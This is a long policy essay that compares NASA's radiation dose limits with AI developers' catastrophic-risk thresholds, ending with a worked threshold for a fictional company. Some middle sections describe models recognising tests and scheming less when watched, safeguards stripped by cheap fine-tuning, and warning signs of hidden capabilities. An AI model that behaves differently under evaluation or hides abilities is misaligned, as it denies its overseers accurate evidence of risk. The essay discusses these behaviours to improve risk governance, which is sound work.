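The same radiation dose carries different risks for different astronauts, so to set one dose limit for everyone, NASA had to choose whose risk to hold to 3 percent. The National Academies describe three options: base the limit on the most susceptible astronaut, on the least susceptible, or on a value in between. NASA chose the first and calculated the limit for a 35-year-old woman. At that dose, older astronauts and men of her age have a mean risk below 3 percent. Women under 35 are more susceptible than she is, but few astronauts fly that young.

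This choice disadvantages older men. On the NASA figures given earlier, an average man of 60 reaches a mean risk of 3 percent at 900 mSv, but he now has to stop at 600 mSv, when his risk is about 2 percent. The National Academies acknowledged that he might think this unfair, but found that NASA could defend it as a tradeoff for giving everyone the same opportunity to fly.

NASA still calculates each astronaut's own REID from age and sex, but the official dose uses the organ weights of a 35-year-old woman for everybody, so a man's recorded dose doesn't fully reflect his own body. Keeping both figures is sensible because the dose determines whether he may fly, and the REID gives him a better idea of the risk he would be accepting.

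A single dose limit also can't cover every kind of harm. NASA has separate limits for the eyes, skin, blood-forming organs, heart and brain. The brain has two career limits, one for all radiation and another, one-sixth as high, for heavy nuclei. A developer similarly needs different tests for biological weapons and for cyberattacks, since a model could be harmless in one field and dangerous in the other.

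The relationship between dose and risk can also change while the limit stays the same. NASA set the trigger for updating its model at 30 percent because modellers' partly subjective choices can easily change the result by 25 percent. The dose that corresponds to a 3 percent mean risk could therefore fall to 420 mSv or rise to 780 mSv before NASA had to act. An astronaut at the 600 mSv limit would then have a mean risk of between 2.3 and 4.3 percent. That range is acceptable for the sake of a stable limit, but only because NASA has published how much the result can change before it must act.

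### A duty to go below the limit

NASA's standard requires the agency to minimise every exposure under the ALARA principle, even when an astronaut is far below the 600 mSv career limit. In one NASA calculation, a large solar storm beyond low Earth orbit exposes four people in a capsule to 214, 210, 259 and 231 mSv, depending on where they sit. The limit for a storm is 250 mSv, so a planner could meet it by protecting the third astronaut slightly better. If the crew surround themselves with water bags and stowed cargo, all four receive between 65 and 68 mSv. At NASA's rate of 3 percent per 600 mSv, this lowers each astronaut's cancer risk by between 0.7 and 1 percentage point.

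A duty to keep reducing risk needs a stopping point, or no design would ever be finished. For storm shielding, NASA tells designers to keep revising until a revision lowers the dose by less than 10 mSv, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 2,000. British law uses a similar principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets a company stop when the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues discuss how ALARP could work for AI alongside two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, risk below the lower one needs little further attention, and the developer must keep reducing any risk in between.

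*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by three safety researchers at the University of York, recommends ALARP for the most advanced AI systems. The paper presents it as a way to assess risk when even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the harm infinite. ALARP lets the developer go ahead once further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. The developer can value a safeguard by the expected deaths it prevents. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a billion saves about eight expected lives a year. At $10 million a life, roughly what American regulators use, it is worth about $80 million a year, before counting future generations. The developer can compare that with the safeguard's cost.

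How well ALARA works depends on who enforces it. NASA's version applies "within the design constraints of the mission", so a programme that has already chosen a small, light spacecraft can call a high dose unavoidable. Dennis Chamberland, a nuclear engineer writing for the American Nuclear Society, points out that in American nuclear plants, where ALARA has worked so well, an outside regulator protects the worker while the owner seeks a profit. NASA sets its own radiation limits under an exemption from federal workplace rules, so it is both operator and regulator, as are most AI companies.

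### How far below the limit astronauts have stayed

Astronauts' doses have so far stayed well below 600 mSv. Sunita Williams and Barry Wilmore went to the space station in 2024 and stayed for 286 days. The Belgian space-weather centre STCE estimates that each received between 150 and 250 mSv, probably nearer the lower figure. The table compares this estimate with figures for two future missions. The lunar figure comes from Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says*, and the Mars figure comes from the National Academies.

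| Exposure | Effective dose | Share of the 600 mSv limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six months on the space station | About 100 mSv | 17% |
| Williams and Wilmore's 286 days | 150 to 250 mSv | 25 to 42% |
| Six months on the Moon's surface | Nearly 200 mSv | About a third |
| 1,000-day Mars mission | About 1,070 mSv | 178% |

Williams has spent 608 days in space, one of the longest totals of any American. If she received the same daily dose on all her flights, her career total would be between 320 and 530 mSv. STCE concludes that both astronauts could make a few more flights without exceeding the limit. For Williams, that conclusion depends on the lower estimate, because at the higher one she would have only about 70 mSv left, less than she would receive in another six-month stay.

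ALARA only partly explains these low totals. Most astronauts make just one or two long flights, and until 2022 the stricter rule kept many of them, especially women, far below 600 mSv. Longer missions will be a harder test of whether NASA keeps doses as low as it reasonably can or lets them rise to the limit.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies do roughly what NASA does by defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

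Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps cause a deadly epidemic. Its experts think a model that can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure would add a risk of 1 in 500 per year if anyone could use it freely, and that a weaker model would add almost nothing. The company makes that ability its capability threshold. Any model that can do this needs safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of 20, so they must stop 95 percent of the misuse that would otherwise succeed. Before each release, the staff check whether the model can guide a novice through the procedure and, if it can, whether the safeguards stop that much misuse.

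The main argument for starting from a risk threshold is that it gives the company a reason for choosing that procedure over an easier one, and for treating 95 percent as enough. A company can also use the same threshold to compare biological misuse with cyberattacks, and spend its safety budget where the remaining risk is largest. The main argument against is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base release decisions directly on the estimates. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

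The conversion does not remove the uncertainty. If the true risk without safeguards is 1 in 50 instead of the estimated 1 in 500, a model that meets every requirement still carries ten times the risk the company meant to accept. But the company makes its estimate once, months before a release, when nobody knows which product it will delay. That makes it harder to bias the estimate towards a convenient answer.

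Feakins and colleagues, writing two years later, object to how much weight AI developers put on the check at release. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence for that. They want developers to maintain a single safety argument from before training until they retire the model. It might start with a decision about whether to train on material about pathogens. For each hazard, the developer would record what it did to remove or reduce the risk, how much risk remains, and who has agreed to accept it. They illustrate this with a worked outline, but the case for it comes from other industries, and they have no evidence yet that it makes AI systems safer. It would still close a gap in the example above, where nobody has to sign off on the remaining risk of 1 in 10,000.

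### When the tests miss an ability

Unlike a dosimeter, which measures the radiation that reaches it, a capability test measures only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a determined user may later get more. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that most of the tools and training techniques they surveyed improved a finished model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Adding them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A model could therefore fail a capability test in March and pass it in June, even if its developer changed nothing.

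How good the tests need to be depends on how common the ability is. Suppose one in ten of a company's new models can do the dangerous procedure, and the tests catch nine out of ten of those. Of 1,000 models, 910 pass, including 10 unsafe ones. If each unsafe model carries a risk of 1 in 500 a year, the average risk from a model that passes is about 1 in 45,000, well within the limit. If the tests catch only half, 50 of the 950 models that pass are unsafe, and the average risk rises to 1 in 9,500, which is over the limit. As models improve, more of them will have the ability, so the average risk from models that pass the same tests will rise.

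Tests can also be too short. Astronauts had reported changes in their eyesight for more than 40 years, and doctors assumed these were isolated and temporary. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), about 29 percent of shuttle astronauts noticed worse vision, compared with 60 percent of those who had made long stays on the space station, some of whom had not recovered years later. NASA still had no health standard for the problem when the report came out. The effect became clear only when people stayed in space for months. An AI agent that behaves well for an afternoon of testing may likewise fail in a new way when a customer leaves it running for weeks.

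### When the model recognises the test

Unlike cosmic rays, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. If it can distinguish a test from real use, it may hide an ability or behave unusually well until the test is over. Repeating the test doesn't fix this, because every run will contain the same error.

As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the safety company Apollo Research trained models to reason about rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The rate of scheming in tests fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the researchers reported that the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and misbehaved less when they did. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the test. A developer that entered "under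 1 percent" in its risk estimate might underestimate how often the model would scheme once deployed.

Car regulators have dealt with a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A developer can similarly build its tests from real tasks and compare the results with a sample of real use. This works for common misbehaviour, but much less well for a model that would misbehave once in a million sessions, since even a large sample might not include such a session.

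### When safeguards weaken after release

Attackers can keep looking for ways around a developer's safeguards long after the developer has measured them. In the example, safeguards that stop 95 percent of misuse bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000 a year. If somebody publishes a trick that gets past them and they now stop only 80 percent, four times as many attempts get through and the risk rises to 1 in 2,500 a year.

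Customers can also remove safeguards by training the model further, known as fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models, with ten harmful examples and for less than 20 cents. A company that hosts its model can screen for harmful fine-tuning or stop offering the service, but it loses both options once it publishes the weights. A company that plans to publish them should therefore assume from the start that the safeguards will stop nothing, and compare the full 1 in 500 risk with its limit.

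NASA crews carry radiation instruments and an alarm, so NASA doesn't rely on the dose it projected before launch. An AI developer likewise needs monitoring and alerts after release. The warning signs below can appear well before any harm occurs.

| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| A new model does worse than the last one on dangerous tasks but better on harmless tasks of similar difficulty | The tests miss the ability, or the model is hiding it |
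| A better prompt or a little extra training raises a test score sharply | The model was more capable than the test showed |
| Users report the model doing something it failed to do in testing | The same |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested, or it behaves better in tests than in real use | The model recognises tests |
| Testers need less time to get past the safeguards than they did at release | The safeguards have weakened |
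| The number of blocked requests falls suddenly, with no fall in traffic | Attackers may have found a way round |

None of these signs proves that the risk is over the limit, and some have innocent explanations. A company should therefore decide before release what level of each sign will trigger a response, and who may then restrict the model without the sales department's agreement. It can also set its capability threshold below the level its experts consider dangerous, as NASA once held astronauts to a working limit of 1 percent to keep them within the 3 percent rule.

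### Missions that would break the limit

No practical shielding will keep a crew below the 600 mSv limit on a journey to Mars. The National Academies estimate that such a mission could exceed the limit by up to 150 percent, reaching 1,500 mSv and, at NASA's rate, a mean risk of about 7.5 percent. NASA would need one waiver for the mission and another for each astronaut. The National Academies knew of no other space agency with a process for granting such waivers. NASA's own process still lacked details in 2021, when Hedvig Hricak, who chaired the Academies' committee, told Scientific American that the agency would probably need waivers for Mars.

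NASA had asked the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, how it should handle such missions. In its 2014 report, the Institute considered it ethically unacceptable to relax the health standards so that a particular long mission could go ahead, and it also ruled out a separate, looser set of standards for Mars. The remaining option was to grant exceptions to the existing standards in rare cases. If NASA raised the limit to 1,500 mSv for the sake of Mars, every astronaut on the space station could receive 1,500 mSv too. With an exception, the limit still applies to everybody else, and NASA has to admit that it is exceeding it.

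The committee built its framework on six ethical principles:

- avoid harm;
- do good;
- seek a favourable balance of risk and benefit;
- respect the astronaut's autonomy;
- be fair;
- keep faith with people who have taken risks for the country.

NASA would apply them at three levels. It would decide whether any mission may exceed the standards and on what conditions, then whether a specific mission meets those conditions, and only then which astronauts may go. An astronaut's willingness to fly therefore can't justify a mission that NASA should not have approved. The committee also wanted NASA to take independent advice before granting an exception and to explain its reasons publicly.

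As Nextgov's *NASA Weighs Ethics of Astronaut Health Risks on Long Missions* (2014) reported, the committee suggested conditions that NASA could require of such a mission. It should:

- have exceptionally great social value;
- be very urgent;
- have benefits that many people will share;
- be better justified than other ways of reaching the same goal;
- be unable to meet the existing standards;
- minimise harm and keep learning from experience;
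- have a rigorous process for informed and voluntary consent;
- give astronauts health care and monitoring for life.

A mission to Mars might not count as urgent, because it could wait 50 years, by which time shielding or faster engines may have cut the radiation dose. A space agency is also a poor judge of whether its own missions have exceptional social value, so the independent advice is essential.

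The condition that the mission can't meet the standards is easy to abuse. Engineers may call better protection impossible when they mean that it is too heavy for the rocket they can afford. In *Managing Space Radiation Risk in the New Era of Space Exploration* (2008), the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, strongly recommended that NASA not violate its radiation limits to fit the engineering a particular budget would pay for. Chamberland makes the same accusation more bluntly, arguing that adequate shielding was impossible only for rockets like those of the 1960s and that crews could now line their ships with lunar soil. His solution is speculative because nobody has built anything like it, but he is right that NASA should have to show why it can't be done. In 2015 NASA's inspector general already expected the agency to seek an exception for radiation risks that it couldn't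 fully reduce. If NASA plans on a waiver decades ahead, it has less reason to develop the shielding that would make the waiver unnecessary.

Some exceptions reduce the total risk. NASA limits the dose from onboard nuclear power sources to 20 mSv a year, but might waive that limit for a nuclear engine that shortens a flight by 90 days. In NASA's example, the shorter flight spares the crew 135 mSv of cosmic radiation, while the engine adds 150 mSv of its own. The crew receive 15 mSv more overall, but spend three months less losing bone and depending on ageing equipment. This exception is much easier to defend than one made to keep a schedule, because the same people bear both risks.

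### What an exception rule for AI should contain

An AI developer may also have a good reason to exceed its threshold. Suppose a new disease is spreading, and a model that would speed up work on a vaccine is over the company's limit for biological risk. Releasing the model would have great social value, be urgent, and benefit almost everyone. The company could give 50 vetted laboratories access for six months, which would provide most of the benefit with a small fraction of the risk of a public release. A rival's new product would meet none of those three conditions, but it is a far more likely reason for a company to want an exception, and some AI companies' policies allow exceptions for that reason.

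Two of the Institute of Medicine's conditions, informed consent and lifelong care, can't protect the public from a release. The best substitute for them is approval by a body that answers to the public and earns nothing from the release. A defensible rule would also contain the following:

- **The excess.** The company publishes the estimated risk next to the limit, as NASA would have to do with 1,500 and 600 mSv.
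- **The alternatives.** It explains why a smaller release, a delay or better safeguards would not do, and it may not count cost or competition as a reason.
- **An end date.** Access stops automatically unless the outside body renews it, which rules out publishing the weights.
- **The running total.** The extra risk counts against the company's budget for later releases, as a Mars flight would stay on an astronaut's record.
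- **A ceiling.** Above some higher probability, nobody may grant an exception.

The company should write its rule for exceptions before it needs one, because it is hard to negotiate well when a finished product is waiting for release. It should also publish how often it uses the rule. If three releases in a row need an exception, the limit is no longer constraining releases, and the company should either change its plans or openly propose and defend a higher limit.

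## What AI developers state today, and a worked threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies for managing the risk of catastrophe from their models, but neither policy states the highest probability of catastrophe the company would accept. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI uses its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The table compares both policies with NASA's old limit.

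| | NASA until 2022 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death from radiation-induced cancer | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats" | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Period | A career | None for the harm; a new risk report every three to six months | None for the harm; checks may continue throughout a model's life |
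| Limit | 3 percent | None that it promises to meet alone; it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe | Risk within "acceptable levels" |
| Confidence | "95 percent confidence level" | None stated | "Appropriate safety margins" |
| Who decides | NASA | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
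| Exceptions | Waivers from NASA | Promises to delay apply only in some competitive situations | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model |

Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with California's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall outside the main focus of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI starts from the legal definition, but its example of more than 50 casualties mentions only deaths, and California also counts serious injuries.

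Both companies do use numbers to describe what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Another is AI progress at twice its normal rate, probably partly because of automated research. If the resources and methods behind AI normally improve ninefold in a year, Anthropic would look for roughly an 81-fold improvement in the same period. These figures help show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they don't set a limit on the remaining risk.

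Some capability thresholds also use a fixed baseline, which prevents the slow rise in total risk that comes from measuring each model against its rivals. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy also required a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer between the company's models and the abilities that would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because, it said, the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. That reason is honest, but uncertainty about how large a margin should be gives a developer more reason to keep a generous one. NASA faced similar doubts about heavy nuclei and kept a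 working limit of 1 percent, below its 3 percent limit.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It therefore has some of the figures needed to set a risk threshold, or at least a process for producing them, but its framework does not include any of these figures.

### What "low" means

Anthropic publishes its conclusions in long risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that appears in many situations but has gone unnoticed. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

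Underneath these words is a formula. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, explains that Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and splits the risk from each into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic could put a range of values on each factor, as NASA does for the quality factor, and calculate a risk distribution. It uses words instead, so readers have to supply the numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 percent, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 percent.

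Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, and both assume that safeguards would miss 40 percent of the harm. Even if they agree with every sentence of the argument, the first gets 2 percent (0.05 × 0.4) and the second gets 0.004 percent (0.0001 × 0.4), a 500-fold difference.

In an earlier risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". By August 2026, its rating for misalignment had risen to "low". According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, the rating rose because Anthropic had become less certain of the individual claims, although they pointed to a very low risk. Greater uncertainty similarly counted against an astronaut under NASA's old rule, but NASA could state how many months of flight time she lost as a result. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and adds that the total risk can't be lower than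 the risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately built into a model, which Anthropic also rates as "low".

The report also contains an example of model error. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Earlier assessments of that risk had assumed better protection than the company had. A careful estimate of how often the filters fail would not have accounted for this error, which was about whether the filters were fully in place.

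In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. However, METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

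These reviews are useful, but readers can't tell from them how far apart the two organisations are. Two experts who both write "low" may differ by more than tenfold. If Anthropic had written 1 in 5,000 and METR 1 in 500, readers would know the size of the disagreement and could ask which factor caused it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic made a firm promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

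It explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still recommends strict safeguards for everyone but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

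The promises to delay that remain depend on who else has a highly capable model, which for Anthropic means one that has crossed its threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
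| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation in which commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its public mission, must both approve the risk report. Without that argument, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves.

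OpenAI added its clause on competitors to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older policy that it still uses. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its previous policy had ruled out any release above "medium risk". Under the conditions in OpenAI's announcement, the company would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

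Such clauses have some justification, because a careful company that delays its release may prevent very little harm if a reckless competitor will release a dangerous model anyway. But each company judges for itself how reckless the others are, and has a financial reason to judge them harshly.

Publishing a probability would show how much risk a company was accepting because of its rivals, although it would not solve this problem. If a developer with a limit of 1 in 100,000 announced that it was releasing a model with a risk of 1 in 10,000, everyone could see that it had exceeded its limit tenfold. Anthropic has made a similar promise without giving a number. It will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

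Companies can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. This threshold is hard to define, and Anthropic published the change and its reasons. But Mowshowitz now expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, and he thinks such changes should be much harder to make. A company could reassure him by testing its next few models against both the old and new wording.

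### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers also build their policies around what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. On its website, Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations resemble a risk threshold, but the company makes them itself and gives no figure that an outsider could check them against. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes its stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside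 accountability.

Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, aims to prevent "severe, large-scale outcomes" from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each area, Meta names specific catastrophes and considers how a model could contribute to them. NASA also began with the harm and worked back to a quantity it could measure. But Meta does not state what probability of each catastrophe it would accept.

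xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers. Under its August 2025 policy, a model could go ahead if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to lie. The company called these figures its criteria for accepting risk.

xAI's thresholds are pass marks for tests, and the company did not tie them to a probability of harm. Whether an answer rate of 1 in 20 is strict or lax depends on how much harm the answers could do. The pass mark for dishonesty is even harder to defend, since a model could lie 49 percent of the time and pass.

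### How the policies score

The non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each one. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

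Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
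| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk thresholds belong to the second row, which has the lowest ceiling. A company that wants better governance can copy much of it from competitors, for instance by appointing a senior risk officer as Anthropic has done. Risk thresholds are harder to copy because every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

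The researchers give two reasons for wanting an explicit figure. A company without one still chooses a level of risk when it decides which safeguards are sufficient, but outsiders can't examine that choice. A published figure also makes it obvious when a company later accepts more risk. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

The scores measure only what companies promise in writing, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful company with a short one. SaferAI staff also helped write the framework behind the benchmark, so a low score partly means that a company had not adopted SaferAI's approach. Several companies have replaced their policies since they were scored. But the finding about tolerance still holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2026 policies use undefined words where they could give a probability.

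### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring a threshold. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A signatory must set criteria in advance for whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if the risks meet them. The criteria would normally use measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards.

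A developer may include estimates of risk in its tiers, but the Code doesn't require a probability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has three tiers for cyberattacks. The highest is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. To add a safety margin, the company assumes a model has reached a tier if it can't rule that out, and it treats test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. These precautions are sensible, but a company can follow all of them without deciding how many deaths it would risk.

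American state laws leave even more to the company. California requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these states sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

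California's fines may discourage companies from setting a numerical risk threshold. SaferAI points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. The state's lawyers could more easily show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk at 1 in 100,000 than a promise to keep it at an "acceptable" level. Legislators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish a figure, even if they let each company choose its own at first.

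### A threshold for a fictional developer

Suppose a developer called Tarn decides to publish a limit of NASA's kind. It releases new models several times a year and offers them only through its own servers. Its threshold might read:

1. **Harm.** The limit covers any event, or connected chain of events, that kills at least 1,000 people and to which a Tarn model makes a material contribution. It makes no difference whether a rival's model could have given the same help.
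2. **Probability.** Tarn will make no more than ten releases in any three years. The chance that any of them contributes to such an event must be at most 1 in 10,000, so each release may carry at most 1 in 100,000. A release begins when Tarn starts to use a model extensively inside the company, and deaths count whenever they occur.
3. **Confidence.** The mean of the risk distribution must meet the limit, after an allowance for the chance that the analysis is wrong. Tarn will publish the 97.5th percentile beside it.
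4. **Review.** Reviewers from outside the company will see all the evidence and publish their own estimate of the mean. If theirs is higher than Tarn's, theirs decides.
5. **Exceptions.** Tarn may not grant itself an exception. Only a public body that earns nothing from the release may do so.

Tarn can defend each part briefly:

| Part | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | Tarn could not insure or compensate for a disaster of this size, and the law already covers smaller ones. |
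| No credit for rivals' models | The total risk would otherwise climb as each company measured itself against the last. |
| Ten releases in three years | Tarn can't gain extra risk by splitting one large step into many small ones. |
| 1 in 100,000 | It implies 0.01 expected deaths for an event that kills 1,000, the same as the HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50. |
| The mean | It is the probability of catastrophe, given everything that Tarn knows. |
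| The 97.5th percentile | It shows how uncertain the estimate is and whether more testing might be worth a delay. |
| Outside review | Tarn profits from a low estimate. |
| No self-granted exceptions | The people at risk have not consented, so the decision belongs to someone who answers to them. |

The budget holds whether or not the releases are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For ten releases at 1 in 100,000 each, that sum is 1 in 10,000.

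For its fourth release, Tarn's staff and advisers produce these estimates, all invented here for illustration:

| Source of risk | Mean chance, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.30 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.10 |
| Loss of control | 0.20 |
| Scenarios that nobody has listed | 0.15 |
| Total if the analysis is sound | 0.75 |

The staff think there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 10 in 100,000. The mean is

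0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.84 in 100,000,

which is within the limit of 1. The 97.5th percentile is 3 in 100,000. Tarn publishes both figures and sends its evidence to the reviewers.

### How a reviewer would attack it

A reviewer would probably first question the 1 percent chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, because it is the easiest figure to dispute and the result depends on it. Anthropic has a large safety staff and still overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. If the reviewer raises the chance to 5 percent, the mean becomes 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.21 in 100,000, and the release fails. The 97.5th percentile rises from 3 to at least 10 in 100,000. The release passes only if the chance of a serious mistake is below about 2.7 percent.

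Nobody can measure the chance that the analysis is wrong precisely enough to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent. Under Tarn's rule the higher estimate decides, so the company would have to make the release safer, which is more useful than arguing about the percentage. It could give access to fewer customers at first, which would lower the risk if the analysis is wrong. At a 5 percent chance of error, the release would pass once that risk fell from 10 to about 5.7 in 100,000.

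**The limit itself.** Tarn chose a comparison that gives a generous number. Other limits would allow much less risk of an event that kills 1,000 people:

| Basis | Highest chance |
|---|---|
| Tarn's threshold | 1 in 100,000 per release |
| HSE's limit for one industrial site, at equal expected deaths | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| American refinery practice, at equal expected deaths | 1 in 10 million per year |
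| NASA's limit for the public at a launch | 1 in 10 million per launch |
| The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, extended to 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion per year |

Even the HSE limit is an imperfect match. It applies to one site for one year, so if Tarn makes ten releases in three years, its yearly risk is about three times the risk of a single release. A British factory below the limit must also keep reducing its risk under the ALARP principle, and Tarn has copied the limit without that duty.

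This criticism is largely right. Tarn can keep 1 in 100,000 as a ceiling if it adds the duty to reduce the risk further and publishes the stricter figures next to its own. It would then have to explain why people who never agreed to its products should bear a hundred times the risk that NASA allows at a launch. The benefits of its models might justify some of the extra risk, but Tarn would need evidence of those benefits.

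**The words "at least 1,000".** A single limit gives the same weight to an attack that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills ten million. Suppose one in ten of the events in Tarn's estimate would be a pandemic of that size. A release at the limit would then carry

1/100,000 × 1/10 × 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths,

a thousand times the 0.01 that Tarn used to justify its number. The figure of 0.01 is correct only if every event kills exactly 1,000 people.

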